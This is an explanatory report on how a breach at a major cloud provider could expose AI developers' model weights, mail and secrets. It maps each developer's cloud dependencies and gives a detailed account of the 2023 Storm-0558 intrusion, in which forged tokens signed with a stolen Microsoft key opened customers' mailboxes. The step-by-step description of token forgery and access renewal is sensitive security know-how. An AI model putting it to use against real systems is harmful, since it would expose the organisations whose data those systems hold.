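# How a breach at Microsoft, Google or Amazon could expose the AI developers that run on their clouds

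## What a cloud provider holds for an AI developer

A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and software from its own data centres. The largest are Amazon (Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, need very large numbers of machines, and firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent many of theirs from these providers. A developer may also use a provider's email, document storage and staff sign-in system. The most valuable thing it keeps with a provider is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough hardware can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

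A developer that rents in this way depends on the provider's security as well as its own. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an attacker who compromises a cloud provider can quickly get into a position to compromise its customers' data or networks. The Board, a public-private panel that reviewed major cyber incidents for the US government, was examining a case in which intruders read the email of senior US officials. The documented cases of this kind concern government departments and other organisations, and none is a known theft of an AI developer's weights. The danger to developers is therefore an inference from routes that intruders have used against others.

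### One sign-in, from a laptop to a stored file

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer wants to open a file of model weights in Azure's storage service. (AWS and Google Cloud have their own versions of the steps below.) The developer has a tenant at Microsoft, a walled-off area for one customer within a service that many customers share. The tenant contains the developer's staff accounts and its rules about who may do what.

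The researcher signs in to Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, with a password and perhaps a confirmation on a phone. The storage service never receives the password. According to Microsoft, Entra ID confirms the researcher's identity and returns a token as proof, which the researcher's software then sends to the storage service with the request for the file.

A token is a signed, time-limited proof of identity that a service accepts in place of a password. It is a short piece of text made up of "claims". According to Microsoft, these include the server that issued the token, the date of issue, the user, and the application the token is meant for. Claims also identify the user's tenant. Microsoft says an access token lasts between 60 and 90 minutes by default, though some kinds last about a day. When one expires, the software can exchange a longer-lived "refresh token" for a new one without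 prompting the user. An access token is a bearer credential, so a thief who copies one from a researcher's laptop can generally use it as the researcher would until it expires.

A thief cannot forge a token without the signing key. Microsoft signs every token with a private key that it keeps to itself, and publishes a mathematically linked public key that any application can use to check signatures but not to make them. A service that receives a token therefore does not need to ask Entra ID whether the token is genuine. This makes checking fast and reliable, but it also makes the private key extremely sensitive. The Cyber Safety Review Board compared signing keys to a provider's crown jewels, since whoever holds one can grant themselves access to anything within that key's domain, without a password, a phone or any contact with the identity service.

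One signing key can be valid for many customers. Microsoft publishes a list of its public keys showing which tenants each is valid for, and in its sample for application builders, some keys are valid for any organisation's tenant. The application is supposed to read the tenant identifier in the token, compare it with the stated issuer, and check that the key may sign for that issuer. Another key in the sample is valid only for personal accounts, and an application should refuse it for anything else. Microsoft also advises builders to fetch keys separately for each tenant, because tenants that share a key today may have different keys later. This suggests that the only separation between two customers at sign-in can be the identifier in the token and the checks on it. Someone with the private half of a shared key could sign a token containing any organisation's identifier.

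These instructions for checking tokens cover applications that Microsoft's customers build. Microsoft exempts its own services, some of which use tokens in a proprietary format, so outsiders can't learn from the instructions how Azure's storage service checks tokens.

Once the storage service has a valid token from the researcher, it checks the researcher's roles and starts the download if one of them covers the file. The developer can grant a role over a single container of files, a whole storage account, or every account in a subscription. A role granted at a broad level also applies to everything beneath it.

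Some credentials bypass Entra ID. A storage account has access keys, which software can use to create signed links. Microsoft says these links set what the holder may do and for how long. Both are secrets, a term for any credential that opens a system, such as a password, access key, certificate or token. An access key isn't tied to a person and doesn't require a second factor. Microsoft recommends that customers use account keys only for prototypes without sensitive data, and disable key access where they can.

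The last piece is the control plane, the management layer through which a customer creates and changes machines, storage, keys and permissions. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives a storage account as an example. The customer creates the account through the control plane, and reads and writes its files through the "data plane". Every control-plane request in Azure goes to one service, Azure Resource Manager. Files stay available when the control plane is down, but the separation is weaker as a security barrier. An administrator's role does not by itself allow reading files with a token, but an administrator whose role includes permission to list the account's keys can use a key to read the files. When an administrator opens a container, Microsoft's web portal automatically uses the account key if the role permits it, and otherwise tries the administrator's own identity.

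### The assets

The file of weights is one of several things that a developer may leave with a provider. Each has its own way in.

| Asset | Where it sits | What opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail and documents | The provider's office software, such as Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace | A token for an employee's account |
| Source code | A code-hosting service or cloud storage | An employee's token, or an access key that an automated program uses |
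| Secrets | A storage service built for secrets; by accident also mail, documents and code | A token for an account that may read them, or a copy of the message or file that contains them |
| Stored weights | Cloud storage | A token with the right role, an account key or a signed link |
| Weights in memory | Rented machines, during training or while the model answers users | Control of the machine or of the software underneath it |

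A single email can give an attacker access to a more valuable system, because staff send each other passwords and keys. Source code shows how the developer trains its models, and it may also contain keys that a programmer forgot to remove.

A cloud provider can encrypt a model's weights in storage, and Google Cloud does so by default. The protection then depends on who holds the encryption key, and Google tells customers that choosing who holds it is an important decision. To train or run the model, however, processors have to work on the weights, which on an ordinary machine sit in memory unencrypted even if the stored file is encrypted. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and is meant to prevent the machine's operator from reading it.

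### Who secures what

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns security "of" the cloud to AWS and security "in" the cloud to the customer. AWS's part runs from the buildings and hardware up to the host operating system and the virtualisation layer, the software that splits one physical machine into several rented ones. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system, secure the programs on it and set its firewall. With a storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer manages the data, chooses encryption options and grants permissions.

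How a cloud provider and its customer divide security work depends on the type of service. Google Cloud assigns most of the work to the customer on rented machines, but takes on most of it for finished software such as Google Workspace. A developer that trains models on rented machines and uses the provider's office software for email therefore has both arrangements at once. Microsoft makes the customer responsible for data, endpoints (laptops, phones and the like), accounts and access management in every case. Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017) lists physical security as the only duty that belongs wholly to the provider.

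Under these general schemes, a file of model weights is customer data like any other. Microsoft has a separate division of responsibility for its AI services. It secures the AI infrastructure, model hosting and platform safeguards, while the customer protects its sensitive data and guards against malicious prompts. This division mainly concerns businesses that use a model, but it also matters to a developer whose model runs inside a provider's own AI service, because the provider is then responsible for securing the hosting.

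Dividing security duties between a cloud provider and its customer does not let either see how the other performs them. A customer can set its own permissions and read the logs that the provider makes available. It cannot examine the identity service's code, see which of the provider's employees can reach the systems that serve its tenant, or watch how the provider stores and replaces its signing keys. AWS instead refers customers to its control and compliance documentation to verify its share of the work. *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, an article in the trade magazine ITPro, observes that customers lack oversight of a tool's underlying security, while the provider lacks oversight of how securely customers use it.

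The customer's disadvantage is clearest after an incident. Google Cloud acknowledges that incident-response duties are not easy to define and that many investigations need the provider's help. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that only Microsoft could identify most of the victims in the 2023 case. Microsoft also charged extra for its more detailed security logs until shortly before the Board's report.

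Microsoft argues that organisations with their own data centres often lack the staff and money to secure them, and that attackers exploit the resulting gaps. Google, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that most cloud breaches come directly from misconfiguration, which mostly means customer mistakes. Both companies are defending a service they sell, but the argument is plausible for most customers, and even a well-funded AI developer might struggle to match a large provider's security team. However, the argument is about how often breaches happen, and some breaches affect far more customers than others. An open storage container exposes the customer who left it open, whereas a fault in a shared identity service can expose many customers at once, including those who made no mistake.

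### Three kinds of breach

It helps to keep three events apart, because they differ in who can prevent them and who can see them.

In **a breach of one customer's account**, an attacker steals an employee's password or token, or finds storage that the customer left open. The attacker gets whatever access that account's roles allow, and other customers are unaffected. The customer is responsible for security against this kind of breach. A developer can make it less likely with narrow roles and strong sign-in checks, look for it in its own logs, and end it by cancelling the account's access.

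In a provider-level intrusion, the attacker compromises the provider's own systems or staff accounts, and the developer may have done everything correctly. An attacker who can forge tokens bypasses the sign-in, so even a strong second factor is of no use. The damage then depends largely on how well the provider has separated its tenants from one another and from its own offices. In the security programme it began in November 2023, Microsoft set a goal of isolating tenants with "no implicit trust between them", so that a compromise in one place does not spread. Customers have little means of checking its progress towards this goal.

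**A breach at a separate vendor.** Developers also give secrets to companies that may run none of their machines, such as identity vendors like Okta or makers of customer-support software. In an early example from 2011, an attacker broke into RSA, whose SecurID product generated sign-in codes for tens of millions of users. The attacker stole secret keys used to generate those codes, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. An attacker with a customer's secrets can sign in to the customer's cloud with valid credentials, which can look to the cloud provider like the customer's own activity.

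In 2023, a group with ties to China that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens and read customers' mailboxes. This took the group through the provider's identity system directly into customers' tenants. A group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, got into Microsoft's own corporate email in an intrusion disclosed in January 2024. A provider's email includes messages from customers, which sometimes contain secrets. An attacker who steals those secrets can use each one to harm the customer it belongs to, as in a breach at a vendor.

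## Which clouds and identity systems the leading developers use

A breach at Microsoft, Google or Amazon can reach an AI developer only through what the developer keeps or runs there. Developers announce their large computing contracts and advertise where customers can buy their models, but they reveal much less about where they store finished model weights or which company runs their staff email.

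A developer often depends on different companies for computing power, model hosting and office systems. When it rents computing power for training, it runs its own software in its own tenant, and its data and unfinished weights sit on the provider's machines. In a hosting agreement, the provider sells the developer's model inside its own product. Microsoft does this through Foundry, Azure's model service, Amazon through Bedrock, and Google through Vertex AI. The provider may run a copy of the model itself or forward each request to machines that the developer controls, so the location of the weights can't be determined from the listing alone. A developer also needs mail, documents, chat and single sign-on, which is one login for all of a company's applications, and it can buy these from a firm that supplies none of its computing power.

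### OpenAI

The most detailed public description of how OpenAI stores a model during training is Microsoft's customer story *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025). OpenAI reads training data from Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-storage service, and saves a checkpoint there every several minutes. A checkpoint records the state of training, including the model's weights, so that engineers can resume after a fault. OpenAI also stores user content there. It limits access by role and encrypts the data twice, once with Azure's automatic encryption and once with what the article calls "self-encryption". The article does not explain who holds the keys to the second layer.

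OpenAI used to have to split very large datasets among many storage accounts. Microsoft then raised the limits so that a single account can hold an exabyte (a million terabytes). This is convenient for engineers, but an account key gives access to everything in its account, so the key to a larger account is more valuable to a thief. The article mentions role-based access but does not say whether OpenAI has disabled account keys.

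The customer story is marketing from April 2025 and predates most of OpenAI's contracts with other suppliers. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft received a 27% stake in the company, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

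OpenAI's largest contract is with Oracle, a software company that also rents out data centres. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), a German investor article with figures as of 4 December 2026, puts OpenAI's commitments at about $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft, $138 billion to Amazon, $22 billion to the cloud company CoreWeave and $20 billion to the chip maker Cerebras. Many of these figures are ceilings, and the Oracle contract starts only in 2027, so they don't reliably show how much OpenAI uses each provider today. The list also omits Google Cloud, with which OpenAI already had a deal by April 2026, as Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

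OpenAI already uses Oracle for training. Oracle says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model released in September 2026, at a campus in Abilene, Texas, according to UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded*. An intrusion confined to Microsoft might have missed the machines that trained this model, but it could still have reached the weights if OpenAI later copied them to Azure to serve customers. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports a further move away from the large clouds. If OpenAI runs the machines on that campus itself, OpenAI, not a cloud provider, will control the layer beneath its software and have to secure it.

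OpenAI's hosting agreements have widened too. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI could sell its products on any cloud, although they would still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft was unable to support them and chose not to. The next day, OpenAI announced that its models and its coding agent, Codex, would be available through Bedrock, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI announces availability across cloud providers* (2026). When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it listed both Azure and Bedrock as outlets. It added Google Cloud in October, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

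Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Even if OpenAI moved all its training elsewhere, Microsoft could still hold copies of its technology, and an intruder at Microsoft might find them. The April announcement does not describe how Microsoft stores what it licenses.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and an amended version discloses minimum payments to three cloud providers, which Anthropic owes even if it leaves the capacity idle. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, by the newsletter writer Sean (2026), puts the minimums at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft's Azure cloud was $30 billion when the companies announced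 it in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Anthropic also rents from smaller suppliers and from a competitor's owner:

- **SpaceX**, the parent company of the AI developer xAI, will supply Nvidia processors under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.
- **Nscale and Lambda**, two smaller AI clouds, have contracts worth up to $86 billion, a figure that thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes from the Wall Street Journal.
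- **Akamai**, an internet infrastructure company, signed a $1.8 billion cloud agreement in May 2026, according to Verdict.

The size of a developer's contract with a cloud supplier is a weak guide to how much a breach there could expose. Any site that serves a model to customers needs a complete copy of its weights, which are small compared with the data and computing power used to train them. If Anthropic runs Claude at a small supplier, an intruder there could take the same weights as an intruder at Amazon. Anthropic does not publish a list of the suppliers that hold weights.

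What Anthropic has published suggests that it uses several clouds. It said in April 2026 that it used over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 processors to train and serve Claude. In another announcement that month, it called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, and said that it also trained and ran Claude on Google's and Nvidia's processors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the filing describes all this computing power as a single resource shared by training, research and customer service, but gives no split between types of processor. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* says that software Anthropic wrote distributes the work among them. This makes it easier to move work away from a supplier in trouble, but it probably also means more copies of the model weights in more places.

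Claude is sold through Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry, and more than 100,000 customers use it through Bedrock alone. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through its relationships with the three large clouds, according to Mint's *Explained*. Anthropic therefore could not leave any of them without losing sales as well as computing power. Its contracts also make leaving harder. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), Anthropic can end the minimum-spend deals if a supplier commits a material breach of contract and does not fix it. Anthropic could also make a partial exit if Microsoft delivered some capacity late. Whether a security failure would count as a breach of contract depends on the terms.

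Anthropic lists its reliance on these suppliers as a business risk, partly because they sell competing models. In response, it set up Anthropic Direct, a programme to lease capacity from outside firms that provide the land, electricity and data-centre operations. Anthropic began signing agreements around the end of September 2026, so the large clouds will probably remain its main suppliers for some time.

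### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is the part of Google that develops the Gemini models. It trains them in Google's own data centres on tensor processing units, or TPUs, which Google designs with help from the chip company Broadcom. Because Google is both the cloud provider and the developer, an intrusion into its shared systems could also give an attacker access to the systems that hold Gemini.

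Because Google develops its models on its own infrastructure, it can inspect parts of the system that a cloud provider's outside customers cannot see. But an attacker who got deep enough into Google would not need to cross into a separate company's tenant to reach those models. The risk depends on how well Google separates model development from its cloud business and its office systems, which is hard to judge from outside. Google also sells Claude and OpenAI's models on its cloud, so a failure there could affect its competitors too.

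Meta builds and runs its own data centres but also rents computing power. AIStockWire counts $65.2 billion of signed contracts for outside computing power, which makes Meta the fourth-largest buyer in its tracker. The total includes optional capacity and does not show whether Meta uses the rented machines for training, serving models or other work. Meta has released the weights of many of its Llama models for anyone to download, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing those. The risk is to its private models, code and training data.

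xAI, the developer of the Grok models, trains mainly in data centres that it built around Memphis, Tennessee. Its parent company has now become a provider itself. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expects in December 2026, and SpaceX plans similar agreements with other firms. An earlier version of the deal let Anthropic cancel most of it with 90 days' notice, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Anthropic can leave SpaceX more easily than it can leave Amazon or Google, but while it stays, it depends on the security of a competitor's owner.

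AI developers that own their data centres still need a sign-in system. If an outside vendor handles logins for Meta's or xAI's engineers, an attacker who compromises that vendor might be able to sign in to machines in the developer's own data centres.

### Mail, documents and sign-on

The leading developers rarely confirm who supplies their office systems, which is sensible because the information would help attackers choose a target. But OpenAI disclosed in a 2024 account of its research security that it builds identity management for its research systems on Microsoft's Entra ID. This does not establish which company runs OpenAI's mail or documents, and OpenAI may have changed its arrangements since.

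OpenAI's documentation for software builders describes a different link to Entra ID. A customer's program running on Azure can present an Entra token to OpenAI, which checks it against Microsoft's published keys and exchanges it for an OpenAI token. An attacker who could forge Entra tokens might therefore be able to use that customer's OpenAI account, within the permissions the customer had set. This arrangement covers customers' programs and is not evidence of how OpenAI's staff sign in.

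Job adverts and vendors' customer lists are weaker evidence still. An advert that asks for experience with Okta may describe a system the company is replacing, and a logo on a vendor's website may refer to one small team. Computing contracts don't reliably identify a developer's email provider either, because a developer can train on Amazon's machines while Google or Microsoft handles its email. This matters because the Microsoft intrusions of 2023 and 2024 exposed mailboxes, and email is the part of a developer's systems that the public knows least about.

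In the table, "office" includes staff sign-on. "None confirmed" means there is no firm public evidence of an outside supplier, though the developer may still use one.

| Developer and type of dependence | Provider | Evidence | Undisclosed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: computing | Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Cerebras, Google | *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz*; Foley; Microsoft on storage in 2025 | Where OpenAI keeps finished weights |
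| OpenAI: hosted models | Azure, Bedrock, Google Cloud | Microsoft; Washington Technology; Slashdot | Who controls each copy of the weights |
| OpenAI: office | Entra ID for research systems | OpenAI's 2024 account | Mail, documents and chat; any change since 2024 |
| Anthropic: computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda, Akamai | Anthropic; Sean; Hindustan Times; thezvi; Verdict | The split between suppliers; which of them hold weights |
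| Anthropic: hosted models | Bedrock, Vertex AI, Foundry | Anthropic | Who controls each copy of the weights |
| Anthropic: office | None confirmed | None | All suppliers |
| Google DeepMind: computing and hosted models | Google itself | Google's ownership of both businesses | How far Google separates Gemini from its cloud customers |
| Google DeepMind: office | None confirmed outside Google | None | Any outside vendors with access |
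| Meta: computing | Its own data centres and rented capacity | AIStockWire on the rented part | What Meta runs on rented machines |
| Meta: office | None confirmed | None | All suppliers |
| xAI: computing | Its own and its parent's data centres | Observer on the parent company | Any use of outside clouds for storage or backup |
| xAI: office | None confirmed | None | All suppliers |

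## How one stolen Microsoft signing key opened customers' mailboxes

The Storm-0558 intrusion of 2023 is the clearest documented case of an attacker using a cloud provider's own secret to get into its customers' tenants. In May and June of that year, the group read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, using tokens it had signed with a stolen Microsoft key. The fullest account comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which took evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, its main competitors and several of the victims. The Board and Microsoft largely agree on how the forged tokens worked, but when the Board finished its review in March 2024, nobody had established how the group got the key.

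Storm-0558, which Microsoft now calls Antique Typhoon, has been active since about 2000. Google's analysts told the Board that at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 was connected to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Investigators also connect Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft from RSA. In those campaigns, the attackers had already looked for the source code of sign-in systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept their keys. The Chinese Embassy denied any involvement in the 2023 intrusion, according to The Record's *Microsoft disputes report that Chinese hackers could have accessed suite of programs*.

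### An old key that still worked

Microsoft runs two sign-in systems, each with its own signing keys. One serves personal accounts, such as those people use for Outlook.com or Xbox. The other, Entra ID (called Azure Active Directory at the time of the breach), serves companies and governments.

The stolen key belonged to Microsoft's consumer system. Its certificate was valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, according to *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, which found the key's public half in archived copies of Microsoft's published key lists. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this after unexpected difficulties in strengthening the consumer key system.

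Replacing signing keys regularly, known as rotation, limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. Microsoft had automated rotation for its enterprise keys, but its consumer system was more than 20 years old, and staff still replaced those keys by hand at long intervals. After a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys in 2021, the Cyber Safety Review Board found. It also had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about old keys.

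By 2023 Microsoft no longer signed anything with the 2016 key, which it described as "inactive". But the public half was still on the list that applications consult when they check a token, so services still accepted signatures made with the private half.

### From a consumer key to company mail

The key should still have opened only consumer mail. It also opened company mail because of a series of changes Microsoft made between 2018 and 2022, which the company described in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023).

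1. In September 2018 Microsoft set up a "common endpoint", a single web address that lists the public keys of both sign-in systems. Customers had asked for it because they were building applications that accept both kinds of account.
2. Microsoft updated its documentation to tell builders that they must check which kind of key had signed a token. It did not update the software libraries, the ready-made code that many builders use for checking tokens. These confirmed that a signature was mathematically genuine, but not that the key was entitled to sign for that kind of account.
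3. In 2022 Microsoft switched its own mail systems to the common endpoint. The developers assumed that the libraries did the whole check, and did not add the missing part themselves.

From then on, Exchange Online would accept a request for a company's mail if the token carried a valid signature from a consumer key. Microsoft's engineers had made a mistake that the company's own documentation warned outside developers about. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key and this flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

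Wiz explains that an attacker with such a key can fill in a token with the victim's details, such as an email address, sign it and send it to the application, which then treats the attacker as the victim. The attacker can forge the token entirely on their own computer, so the customer's portal has no record of it being issued.

A separate flaw made the access easier to keep. According to Microsoft's technical analysis (2023), Storm-0558 used forged tokens to enter Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Exchange mail, and then called an internal function that issues access tokens for Exchange Online. The function would also issue a new token to anyone who presented one it had issued earlier, so the group could renew its access with tokens from Microsoft's own mail system.

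Storm-0558 used scripts that could download messages and attachments, find whole conversations and list the folders in a mailbox. The scripts could send their requests through proxy servers, which hide where traffic comes from. The group sometimes used servers near its targets, probably so that the traffic would look ordinary.

### What the group read

The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Microsoft had first said that about 25 organisations were affected. The US victims included the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives. The individuals included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Nicholas Burns, then ambassador to China, and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. Outside the United States, the group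 reached four government bodies, three private organisations and four educational ones.

The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, describes the stolen data as unclassified. The data was still useful to a foreign government because several of the State Department accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing in June 2023.

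The earliest malicious access that Microsoft identified was on 15 May 2023. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, since the standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days.

The stolen key could open almost any mailbox on the service, but the group broke into mailboxes at only 22 organisations. Microsoft believes the group held back to avoid detection. The Board thinks it also concentrated on valuable and urgent targets. On either explanation, the group's goals and tolerance for risk limited the attack, rather than any barrier between tenants. The Board named no AI developer among the victims, but it did not publish a full list. A developer with its mail on Exchange Online would have had no better protection against a forged token than the State Department.

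### How the State Department noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 the department's security staff noticed unusual access to their mail systems. The next day a rule they had written, which they called "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts.

The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to the contents of Exchange Online mailboxes. State's staff had listed all the applications that normally opened the department's mailboxes, and set the rule to report departures from the usual pattern. It had raised false alarms before, and normal activity could have caused these alerts too. Staff rated them as a moderate concern but investigated, and contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday. By the following Monday they had found that an intruder had been in six accounts. They later found seven more, one by analysing a server the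 attackers had rented.

State had this log only because it paid for Microsoft's premium "G5" licence, which few, if any, of the other victims had. HealthITSecurity's *CISA Warns Critical Infrastructure of APT Actors Targeting Outlook Online* quotes CISA and the FBI as saying they knew of no other logs or events that would have detected the activity. CISA later imitated the theft in a test and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. But a customer also needed people to study those entries. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult.

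Microsoft's investigators at first wrongly assumed that the attackers were stealing genuine tokens, probably with malware on victims' devices. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its own investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. Microsoft's analysts then noticed that the tokens in use did not match any in the company's logs. On 26 June they found that someone had signed the tokens with the old consumer key.

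This discovery made the intruders easy to follow. No Microsoft system signs company tokens with a consumer key, so every such request had to come from them. According to the Board's timeline, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. Microsoft says it blocked tokens signed with the key in Outlook Web Access on 27 June, replaced the key on 29 June and blocked its remaining uses for affected consumers on 3 July. Microsoft's dates fit better, since the Board itself puts the discovery of the key's role on 26 June.

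On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that it was a victim. Microsoft first said that the group took Commerce's data on 21 June, but logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. Commerce did not have the premium licence. Microsoft switched on the enhanced logging, but this recorded only new activity, and Microsoft had not collected the equivalent data for earlier weeks. It gave the department some other logs and internet addresses to search for. Commerce told the Board that the incomplete data prevented it from fully assessing the damage. British victims had the same gap in their data, so the National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

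Microsoft warned individual victims by email, text message and authenticator app, but some took the notices for spam. Congressman Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it directly in his account instead of following the link. He learned what had happened when the FBI contacted him a month later.

### How the key got out

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft and assigned a team to each. The hypotheses included an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it and an adversary with a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 Microsoft gave a detailed explanation of the theft and announced that it had completed its technical investigation.

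According to this account, a system that signed consumer tokens crashed in April 2021 and left behind a "crash dump", a snapshot of its memory. The software should have removed any key from the snapshot, but a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of events, left the key in. Staff then moved the file from Microsoft's isolated production network to a debugging system on its internet-connected corporate network. Scans for stray credentials missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who could reach the debugging system. Microsoft no longer had logs that would show the theft, but called this the most probable route.

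Microsoft had never found a crash dump that contained the key. It realised the mistake soon after publishing its account and admitted it to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023, but did not correct the account publicly until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft also revised its explanation of the race condition, which affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key was in it. For six months, customers therefore had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

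Despite the correction, Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key out of the secure environment, and that the group then found it through the engineer's account. The Board was less persuaded, noting that after the mistake was discovered, Microsoft considered the crash dump no more probable than other explanations.

The evidence for an earlier intrusion in 2021 is better. In 2020, Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, which made 5G network software. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, the group captured a token from the device and reused it to enter Microsoft's network as that employee. Between April and August 2021, it searched internal documents for information about identity systems and Azure management. Microsoft has no direct evidence of a link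 to the 2023 intrusion, but suspects one mainly because it knows of no other occasion when the group was inside its network.

The Board also did not determine whether the group took other keys or sensitive data. Microsoft says it has replaced every consumer signing key that was valid at the time and moved the new keys to the more secure store it uses for enterprise customers. Once the stolen key stopped working, the group tried to forge new tokens, failed, and turned to phishing, which means tricking people into giving up their credentials. This is good evidence that the group had no other working key. But Microsoft still does not know how the group got the first key, so it cannot be sure that it has blocked the method the group used.

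### The dispute over what else the key could open

In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) said it had seen the forged tokens used only on Outlook Web Access and Outlook.com. Ten days later, Wiz published an analysis arguing that the key was much more powerful than this implied.

Wiz compared old and new versions of Microsoft's public key lists. One key, present since at least 2016, had disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023, and its digital fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. The researchers then worked out which kinds of application relied on a list containing that key. Applications built on version 1.0 of Microsoft's sign-in protocol did not. Some built on version 2.0 did, depending on whose accounts they accepted.

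| Accounts the application accepts | What a token forged with the stolen key could do, on Wiz's analysis |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Impersonate any personal user |
| Personal accounts and those of any organisation | Impersonate any personal user; impersonate an organisation's user if the application did not check that the key was the right kind |
| Accounts of any organisation, but not personal ones | Nothing, unless the builder had used the common key list by mistake |
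| Accounts of one organisation only | Nothing |

Wiz named the document storage services SharePoint and OneDrive, the chat service Teams, and customers' own applications that offer a "Login with Microsoft" button. Microsoft did not add the missing check to its libraries until July 2023, and Wiz estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable.

Microsoft's spokesperson told The Record that many of the claims in Wiz's post were "speculative and not evidence-based". The company later called them "hypothetical attack scenarios" that it had not observed in practice. Wiz replied that Microsoft's security response team had reviewed the post before publication, and the post ends by thanking Microsoft for help with its accuracy. CyberScoop's *Microsoft downplays damaging report on Chinese hacking its own engineers vetted* reports that Shir Tamari, who wrote the post, said Microsoft's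 engineers had corrected parts of his analysis and "eventually they approved everything". Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker who was not involved in the research, called it "unimpeachable".

Microsoft and Wiz disagreed less about the technology than these exchanges suggest. Microsoft was mostly describing what it had seen the group do, while Wiz was describing what the key allowed. TechRadar's *Microsoft denies Chinese hackers could have cracked its cloud services too* reports Microsoft as saying that the flaw affected only applications that accepted personal accounts and also had the validation error. Wiz agreed that an attacker would normally need such an error to impersonate a company's employee. But Wiz also counted the personal accounts in applications that accepted them, which an attacker could impersonate without any such error because the key was valid for those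 accounts.

The Cyber Safety Review Board later supported Wiz's view that the group could have used the key against other Microsoft and third-party applications, some of which trusted the key by design and others because of faulty checks. The board also reported that Microsoft was confident, based on extensive log analysis and on tracking the group directly, that the intrusion had affected only Exchange Online. The public evidence shows theft only from mailboxes. The group could also have reached SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams or customers' own applications under the conditions Wiz set out, but no one has shown that it did.

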